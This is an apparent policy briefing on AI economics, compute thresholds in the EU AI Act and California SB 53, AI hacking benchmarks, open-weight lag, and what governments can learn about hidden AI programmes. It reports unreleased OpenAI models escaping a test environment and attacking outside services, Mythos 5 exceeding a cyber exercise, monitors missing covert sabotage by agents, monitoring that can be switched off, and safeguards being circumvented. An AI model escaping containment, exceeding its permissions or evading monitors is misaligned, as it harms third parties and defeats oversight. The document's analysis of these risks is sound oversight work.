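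None of these forecasts assumes that AI can replace people completely. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that if machines could do every human task, the economy could grow by 45 percent a year. AI that speeds up AI research would bring full replacement closer, but past data are little help in estimating how likely it is.

AI investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. The Council suggested that this growth had already ruled out the lowest few forecasts, but the argument is weak. Half a year at that rate raises GDP by about 0.65 percent, which is below Acemoglu's lowest figure. More importantly, a data centre counts towards GDP when someone builds it, even if nobody ever finds a good use for it, and the Council states in a footnote that the 1.3 percent came before any productivity gains. VoxEU's *From AI investment to GDP growth* (2026)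 also finds that a sizeable part of the effect is lost through imports.

A better reason to doubt the lowest forecasts is that models have improved since. Acemoglu published his in 2024, before models could do most of the long software tasks they now complete, so AI can probably do a larger share of work than he assumed. Yearly statistics will not soon show whether the low forecasts are right, because productivity growth often moves by more than 0.2 points for other reasons. An extra 1.8 points a year would be easy to see, but it has not appeared yet.

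### Can productivity pay for the spending?

In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) argued that AI spending was on an unsustainable path. He estimated that to support this spending until 2030, advanced economies would need productivity growth of 3 percent a year, about twice the current rate.

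Martens supposed that technology companies make up a tenth of the economy and invest $1 trillion in AI, and that this raises productivity by 3 percent in the other nine-tenths. GDP then rises by 2.7 percent. If the technology companies collect half of the gain, GDP must be about $74 trillion for them to recover their $1 trillion (Martens wrote $72 trillion). The advanced economies' combined GDP was $75 trillion, so the investment only just breaks even.

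The calculation does not support the claim about yearly growth, because it compares the whole investment with a single year's gain. If productivity rises by 3 percent and stays at that level, the companies collect another $1 trillion each following year. Martens also credited AI with the full 3 percent, although he said about half of that growth would have happened anyway.

His cost estimate also contains a slip. He projected AI investment of $2.5 trillion in 2030 and called it 7 percent of world GDP, but it would be 7 percent of world investment and less than 2 percent of world GDP.

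A corrected version of the calculation is still useful, because the spending has turned out to be recurring. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, or about $1 trillion a year. To cover that,

required rise in output = yearly spending ÷ (GDP × 0.9 × share of the gain that suppliers collect)

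With Martens's figures, this is 1 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 0.5), or about 3 percent. AI would have to keep output in the rest of the economy 3 percent above what it would otherwise have been for as long as the spending continued, but it would not have to add another 3 percent every year. If competition cut the suppliers' share to a quarter, the required gain would double to about 6 percent. Covering electricity, staff and a return for investors would raise it further.

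A 3 percent rise outside the technology companies comes to 2.7 percent of GDP, which is more than Acemoglu's forecast but well below Goldman Sachs's. So Martens was wrong about the growth rate but right that the spending requires far more growth than the most cautious economists expect. Even if Goldman Sachs is right, that rise would take about four years.

You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, far short of $1 trillion. Someone has to finance the gap until revenue passes that level, which would take a little over a year and a half if revenue tripled every year, or more than four years if it grew 50 percent a year.

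### When the spending is itself a risk

Much of that finance is debt. On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

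Anthropic's expansion shows how an AI company and its suppliers become financially linked. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that funds the expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support to the data centres. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom and Google would face large claims just as they lost a major customer.

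The boom can hurt a country with little AI industry of its own. The Bank thinks demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. For a government whose debt equals a year's GDP, a quarter-point rise eventually costs 0.25 percent of GDP a year. If taxes take a third of output, the growth in Acemoglu's lowest forecast would bring in only about 0.3 percent of GDP in extra revenue after a decade. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that Europe could face this kind of squeeze if it adopts AI as slowly as it adopted earlier information technology.

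The Bank also acknowledged that AI investment had supported global growth, and people who expect the spending to pay off can point out that demand has repeatedly beaten expectations. OpenAI had projected that its revenue would roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028, but its annualized revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Lenders have noticed this growth, and $4.5 billion of the debt for Anthropic's chips has no guarantee from Broadcom, although investors wanted 8.5 percent interest on it, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed part.

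Strong demand makes a crash less likely, but the debt remains just as interconnected. Sales could grow quickly and still fall short of what borrowers have promised to pay. A finance ministry can monitor both risks by comparing each quarter's revenue with the payments due over the following year, and by tracking how much of the debt is guaranteed by equipment suppliers.

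## Estimating the risks of more capable models

The danger of AI models has no standard unit, unlike the debt behind AI, which a finance ministry can count in dollars. Legislators who wanted a number have mostly used training compute because it is the easiest to get. A developer that uses more than a set amount takes on legal duties, regardless of what its model can do.

### Compute thresholds in law

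Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers' duties under the Act have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine developers from August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a compute threshold ten times higher and mainly requires disclosure.

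| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Rough cost of such a run | $16 million | $160 million |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state; above $500 million in yearly revenue, also publish and follow a safety plan |
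| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The costs are based on the earlier example of H800 chips at $2 an hour. If the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 percent a year, then in three years a training run at the European threshold will cost about $5 million, and the law will apply to much smaller companies than it does today.

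GPT-6 Astra's training took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 94 times the European threshold and about nine times the Californian one. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the European amount. By DeepSeek's account, the extra training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost only $294,000, so R1 stayed below both thresholds too. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users, but only after someone notices the model.

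### The case for thresholds and the case against

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without learning anything else about the model. Evading a threshold is hard because a developer that cuts its compute to stay below it generally gets a weaker model. Better indicators of risk are available only later, since nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before its release.

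Heim and Koessler conceded that compute is a crude proxy for danger. They wanted regulators to use compute thresholds as an "initial filter" to choose which models to examine, then use test results to decide what each developer must do about the danger.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that compute thresholds were themselves an unsound filter. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and in mid-2024 no released model had reached the higher threshold. Researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and better data and training methods were making small models as good as much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

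That comparison uses model size, but the laws are written in terms of operations, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. The example still holds when measured in operations. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama was released seven months later and is the better model, yet training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth as much.

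How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. If passing the threshold only means notifying a regulator and running some tests, doing so for a harmless model wastes a little of its developer's money, but a dangerous model below the threshold may get no scrutiny. Changes in how developers build and run models have made it more likely since 2024 that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold.

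Reasoning models are the clearest case. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. SB 53 and a recital in the EU Act both include compute from the later stages. That looks like the better choice now that reinforcement learning takes a large share of training, but the total still doesn't reflect the extra ability a developer with an efficient method gets from each operation.

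Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, weakens the link further. The same recital covers the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the developer should count the compute used to produce those answers, but would not count the compute used to train the stronger model.

Neither threshold counts the compute used for inference, which Hooker singled out because users can improve a model's results by letting it work longer. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. For a model like V3, with 37 billion active parameters, a hacking attempt of 100 million tokens takes at least 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An attacker could make roughly 450,000 such attempts before using as much compute as V3's training did.

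Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and for two and a half years after its release, most of the best models used less than three times that. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have caught the best models, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of them. A compute threshold can therefore catch the first model with a new ability, if legislators set it low enough. At any level, it is much worse at catching later models that reach the same ability with less compute.

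Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with one that is adjusted each year to capture a set percentile of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures. This threshold would not become outdated as a fixed one does, but it would capture the same share of models whether that year's models were all harmless or all dangerous. Developers also could not be sure before training whether a model would exceed it.

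### Testing for the ability itself

A regulator can test a model's hacking ability by having it try to break into computers. Hacking is the dangerous ability with the most test results, and also the one behind the best-known surprise. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

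Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Most of the benchmarks test exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead. Sceptics had suspected that the claims about Mythos Preview were marketing. Some of them had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, and they were right that those two performed similarly.

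The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview produced one minor flaw and four false alarms when used on curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in discovery was probably mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

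If a leader's staff had known exactly how much compute went into Mythos Preview, a training run 2.6 to 5 times larger than the trend would have been a reasonable sign that a better model was coming. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so seven months of growth is a factor of 5^(7/12), or about 2.6. If better algorithms contribute another factor of three a year, matching seven months of progress through compute alone would take a factor of about 5.

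A higher training cost would not have indicated better hacking in particular. The same training budget produced a clear jump in exploiting vulnerabilities and a doubtful one in discovering them, and no single cost figure can predict both. Cost also does not show when the ability arrived, because the internal version that roughly matched GPT-5.5 and the version that beat it both came from the development of the same model. Anthropic learned what the model could do by testing it. Extrapolating from earlier test scores would have worked better than extrapolating from costs, because the scores measure hacking, but that forecast would still have been off by seven months.

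Tests come late in a model's development, though. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed that American developers let a standards body test their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. By then the developer has already paid for training, and the weights could be stolen. Heim and Koessler's argument is strongest here, because a regulator can use a compute figure to identify months ahead which developers to visit.

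Test results also depend on safeguards that may fail. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with protections against misuse, and kept its unrestricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for trusted organisations. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using either model, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's protections and could use it to search for software flaws. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it suspended access for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after Anthropic fixed the problem. A leader who saw only the protected model's test scores would have underestimated what users could do with it.

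### From ability to harm

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one, Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. That share should have risen if the leap in AI models' hacking ability had led directly to harm.

A poll like this can rule out a large change in a common problem. For two polls of n people each, with a share p reporting an incident in the first, the smallest rise that stands out from chance is about

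1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 2,021 adults in March for Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). If 10 percent of adults reported an incident in one poll of about that size, the share would have to rise by nearly 2 percentage points for a second poll to detect the change, and by somewhat more once the pollster weights the answers. The polls would almost certainly reveal a doubling of incidents, but they could easily miss a rise from 10 to 11 percent, which would be more than two and a half million adults.

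Such a poll would miss rare disasters. If an attack closed a hospital that treats 10,000 people, a sample of 2,000 would include an average of 0.07 of those patients. Many victims do not know that they are victims, particularly if a foreign intelligence service has copied their data but not yet used it. Firms and public agencies, the main targets of the kind of attack that Mythos is good at, do not answer household surveys. Verizon's yearly study of more than 22,000 data breaches, summarised in Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent of cases and with stolen credentials in 13 percent. Some of that data probably predates Mythos, so it is useful mainly as a baseline for the next edition.

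The wording of survey questions can also hide a change in harm. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), which surveyed 4,682 adults in the spring, found that about nine in ten had encountered a cyberattack or attempted scam, and that 17 percent had lost money to one. A share already near 90 percent has little room to rise. To track harm, a survey needs separate questions about attempts and losses over a fixed recent period, such as the past three months.

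The timing of Epoch AI's polls limits what we can infer from them about Mythos. The first poll came two months after Mythos Preview, so its baseline already includes any increase in April or May. The second came before the run of critical flaws that people in the industry named "Black October". Lambert, a commentator sympathetic to open models, described that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though much of the evidence was still about disclosed flaws rather than damage.

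Counts of software flaws are an ambiguous measure of risk. In June, large organisations published around 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). Developers can fix a flaw once it is found, but attackers can study the fix and target users who have not installed it. The same count could therefore come before a safer year or a worse one, depending on how fast people update their software.

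The polls may have stayed flat because restricting Mythos worked, because defenders made enough repairs in time, or because criminals are slow to change methods that already make them money. If the restriction worked, its success would be temporary, because other developers were working towards the same ability.

### How long before anyone can have it

A company can monitor a closed model's users, refuse dangerous requests and ban people who make them. None of this works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The delay between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open one is therefore the time defenders have to prepare.

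Two organisations measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests each model on a set of short tasks and on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that the model must take over step by step. It then finds the closed model with the most similar results and compares release dates. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

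In October, Epoch AI used its cyber index to estimate the delay at six to seven months. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed model had reached 171, as Mantell and Stewart reported. The two methods use different tests but give similar estimates.

A gap in scores is a much less reliable guide to the delay. British and American testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2 percent in July, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The developer released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to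 reach the level of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was five months old when the weights appeared, though the July scores might have suggested a delay of years.

On one small simulated network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is effectively a tie with so few attempts. Neither model could take over the hardest network, though GPT-6 Astra had already done so. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results are roughly an upper limit on what the model could do to a well-run company.

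Defenders had about seven months from April, when Glasswing's members got Mythos Preview, until a model of that class was free to download. A government can use this lag to plan its repairs. When a closed model shows a new hacking ability, the government's agencies should aim to repair the most important systems within four months, the short end of AISI's range, and not count on having longer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027.

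Prices fall along with the delay. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at list prices, so the same money buys about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

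But cheaper AI adds little risk once AI is a small part of an attacker's costs. If a gang spends $5,000 on choosing a victim, moving the stolen money and avoiding the police, cutting its AI bill from $85 to $1 lowers the total by less than 2 percent. Cheaper AI matters most for people who previously had to hire an expert, and for attacks that a program can repeat against thousands of targets without human help.

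American oversight has been weakest for open models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Risks without a data series

The risk from hacking is easier to estimate than the risk of a biological attack made possible by AI. Hacking happens every day, testers can simulate it safely, and insurers and police forces count some of the damage. Testers can also measure what a model knows about pathogens, but there is no series of past attacks from which to estimate how often that knowledge would lead to deaths.

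There is no cost series or record of catastrophes for loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster has the same chance q of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − q)ⁿ. Four years without a disaster, roughly the time since GPT-4, are compatible at the usual 95 percent level with any q up to 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 percent a year. However, q has presumably changed over that time, because the models have changed so much.

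Researchers can measure parts of the problem. Clark describes an experiment in which researchers at Imperial College London and AISI told coding agents to insert a harmful change into otherwise legitimate work, sometimes spreading it over several updates. The weakest standard monitor missed 93 percent of the successful attacks that agents spread over several updates, and four monitors together missed 47 percent. These figures measure how often people would catch an agent that was trying to deceive them, but not how often a real agent would try, because the researchers told these agents to.

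Tests of what models do unprompted, such as OpenAI's test for exceeding permission, come closer to estimating risk. But even if a model does not recognise the test, its rate of misbehaviour doesn't measure whether anyone could stop it or how much damage it would do first. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of this kind and agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. That reason weakens with every rise in the capability index, and no one has worked out the score at which it no longer holds.

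## Finding out what companies and states keep secret

METR based its view that Anthropic's models posed little risk in mid-2026 on an internal report that Anthropic has published only in part. Much of a leader's briefing also relies on incomplete information. Staff estimate costs from chip counts, compare the models they can buy, and hear about accidents when a company chooses to disclose them. They can estimate some of the missing information without inside access, and request or legally require some of the rest.

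### What stays hidden, and from whom

| Hidden matter | Who usually knows | Who usually does not |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and methods | The developer; its cloud supplier knows roughly how much compute it used | Rivals, the public and most governments |
| Unreleased models | The developer's staff, sometimes a government testing institute | Customers, rivals and the public |
| Use of AI inside the company | The developer's staff | Almost everyone else |
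| Safety evidence | The developer and, in part, invited reviewers | The public and most legislators |
| Military and state programmes | The state and its contractors | Other states and often its own parliament |

Secrecy about methods is fairly recent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pointed out in August 2026 that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Companies now reveal little about how they scale up reinforcement learning, although it has driven much of the recent progress.

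A leader who looks only at released models will usually underestimate how capable the best existing models are. A developer takes weeks or months to test a model and prepare it for customers, and its own staff can use it in the meantime. At the two rates of progress considered earlier, 14 and 27 points a year on the capabilities index, a three-month delay hides a gain of about 3.5 to 7 points. Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

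A company has as much reason to hide a failed training run as a breakthrough, so its silence is not evidence of either. The best public model gives a lower limit on the capabilities that exist, and the usual delay before release gives a rough idea of how much more capable the best unreleased model might be.

### Following the chips

Making, selling, housing and powering the chips that a frontier model needs all leave evidence. Chip makers publish their revenue, for instance, and dividing it by typical prices gives a rough estimate of how many chips they sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s.

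Sales records are much worse at showing who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and SpaceX rents some of its own to its AI competitors Anthropic and Google. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is less than half of what Nvidia alone had sold, and many of those 6.1 million came from Google or Amazon. Most of the remaining chips probably do ordinary work, such as choosing advertisements or serving cloud customers, but a government that watches only these five companies could not confirm that.

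Epoch AI estimates each company's computing use by looking for a disclosed figure and a second one to check it against. OpenAI has said it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it comes from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 842,000 to 1.7 million, which is too wide for a briefing to rank Anthropic against a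 company with a similar estimate.

### Looking at the buildings

Data centres are hard to hide. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. Satellite images show the buildings going up and the cooling equipment arriving, often months before the chips start work. Permits for generators and grid connections can show how much power the owner expects to use, though owners sometimes get permits for sites they never finish. Images and permits can therefore give a government earlier warning than any benchmark.

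An analyst can turn power into computing capacity with a simple formula:

H100-equivalents = megawatts of computing equipment × H100-equivalents per megawatt

A data center's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power, and satellites cannot see the chips. On Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts will run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, but the GB200s have the computing capacity of 121,000 H100s. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana has more than 600 megawatts of computing equipment. An analyst who assumed it held Nvidia's usual mix of chips would overestimate its capacity by about a quarter, because it runs on Amazon's own, less efficient chips. Another common mistake is to use the power of the whole site, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times that of the computing equipment because cooling and other systems also need electricity.

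Images also do not show who rents the machines or whether the machines are training a model or serving customers. Small sites may escape notice, because a system with a hundredth of Colossus's chips would need only about 3 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. One such system could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites.

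### Surveys of supercomputers

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources for systems built from 2019 to early 2025. They found about 500 with at least 1 percent of the performance of the most powerful system at the time. The United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China 15 percent.

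The survey estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It found a larger share, about half, of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. That list cannot include runs kept entirely secret, so the share of their systems that the survey found is unknown.

Low coverage distorts the national shares little if the survey misses the same fraction of capacity everywhere. Pilz and colleagues think their distribution is broadly representative. But if they had found 20 percent of American capacity, 10 percent of Chinese capacity and 15 percent of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 63 percent for the United States and 25 percent for China, rather than the survey's 75 and 15 percent. Staff who use the survey's shares should show ranges at least that wide.

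Smuggling distorts the totals differently, because a smuggler typically buys chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal, and the records place them there. Renting has a similar effect, because a survey by location counts chips in the country where they sit, even if a foreign company uses them.

Both errors matter most for the country with fewer chips. Suppose one country has 8 million chips on record and its rival has 1 million. If 300,000 of the first country's chips are actually in the rival's data centres, the first country has lost less than 4 percent of its chips, but the rival has gained 30 percent. If the rival also rents 500,000 chips in the first country, it can use 1.8 million, leaving the first country with 7.2 million. The lead is then four to one instead of the recorded eight to one. Whether chips are smuggled or rented still matters for policy, because a government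 can order its cloud companies to cut off a foreign customer but can do little about chips that have already left.

Secret state programmes are the hardest to uncover. A state that wanted to train a frontier model from scratch would need a site big enough to notice, and companies now own most such sites. Their share of the AI supercomputer performance in the survey rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. But a defence ministry can also adapt a company's model, or download an open-weight one, and run it on a modest number of chips in an existing building. Discovering that takes spies, intercepted messages or an official willing to talk. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to direct more of this effort at Chinese laboratories, regulators and chip companies. Such evidence can show a programme's purpose, but a leader has few ways to check it independently.

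### A precedent from the Cold War

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defence from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. The agency's account, *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles, 1970–1975* (1976), shows that the change came mainly from new information about Soviet prices, rather than from evidence that the Soviet Union had far more weapons than the agency had believed.

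The CIA could not trust the published Soviet defence budget, so its analysts made their own estimate. They counted forces and weapons, largely from intelligence such as satellite photographs, and multiplied each count by an estimated cost in roubles. The agency later learned that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had assumed, so each weapon cost more. The new estimate implied a much heavier burden on the Soviet economy, but the agency's picture of Soviet forces hardly changed.

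Estimates of a rival's AI spending can go wrong in the same way. If analysts believe a country bought 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, they will estimate its spending at $3 billion. If they then learn that it paid smugglers $45,000 a chip, their estimate will rise to $4.5 billion, although the country can train exactly the same models as before. Staff should record the number of chips and the price of each separately, so that a leader can see which one changed.

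### What governments can require

Governments can obtain some of the hidden figures if they have the legal power to request them. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers its training compute, training time, energy use and data, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data. Officials who use this power need much less of the guesswork described above. However, the Act reveals least about unreleased models and state programmes, because it largely exempts research on a model before it goes on the market and does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

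California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further in one respect by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company. California also requires summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including Hugging Face. According to IFP, neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. They would also have to send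 the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

Governments can learn more by testing models themselves, under agreements with the developers. Britain's AISI ran a hacking exercise on Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, a test that ordinary customers could not have run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 33 percent, but even the low end is alarming. AISI had left the internet connection on, which was its standard practice at the time, and this revealed the problem but also allowed the model to cause harm.

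Most of these agreements are voluntary. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, warned that voluntary sharing with the US government already faced hurdles and would probably prove inadequate as companies had more to lose by being open. It recommended that the White House prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary sharing fell short. Preparing the plan early makes sense, since a company is most likely to stop cooperating when it has something serious to hide.

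### Reporting what drives progress

Laws and tests rarely cover how much of each improvement comes from more compute and how much from better methods, though this would help most with forecasting. IFP proposed that developers publish a breakdown of their progress into pre-training, post-training, better algorithms, better data, distillation and scaffolding (the software around a model), all measured in "effective compute". They would also report how they divide their compute between research, training and customers, how much research they delegate to AI, how often people review that work, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

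Such a breakdown would help estimate more precisely the yearly gain from better algorithms, the main unknown in the earlier estimate that ten times the compute adds 8 to 15 points on the index. A government thinking of paying for a very large training run would want to know whether the true figure is closer to 8 or 15.

IFP would leave this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. This is the weak point of the plan, because companies stopped publishing such figures when it suited them, and IFP relies mainly on their employees and industry bodies to press them to resume. Companies would find it harder to ignore a duty to give the figures to a government body in confidence. In the United States, the natural choice is CAISI. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year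 and the right to place its staff inside the companies.

### When withheld evidence changes the verdict

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how access to a company's internal documents can change an outside assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version. They accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

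The monitoring is meant to catch AI agents that misbehave while working inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring does not cover all of this work and that there are simple ways to switch it off. The public version leaves out the specific weaknesses, so a careful reader could have learned that the monitoring had gaps, but not that an expert who saw the details would think worse of it.

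A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the private version of that report and a large amount of other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic controlled the access in both cases. It could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions. The commentator SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers should host outside evaluators much as banks host government supervisors.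 The comparison makes the proposed oversight sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Still, METR published two conclusions that Anthropic presumably did not want, which is some evidence of independence in practice.

### The case for keeping secrets

Companies have a serious argument for keeping their methods secret. Most research spending goes to finding out what works, so a competitor or foreign government that could read the results would save much of that cost. The leading company would then have less reason to pay for research, and everyone might develop AI with dangerous abilities sooner.

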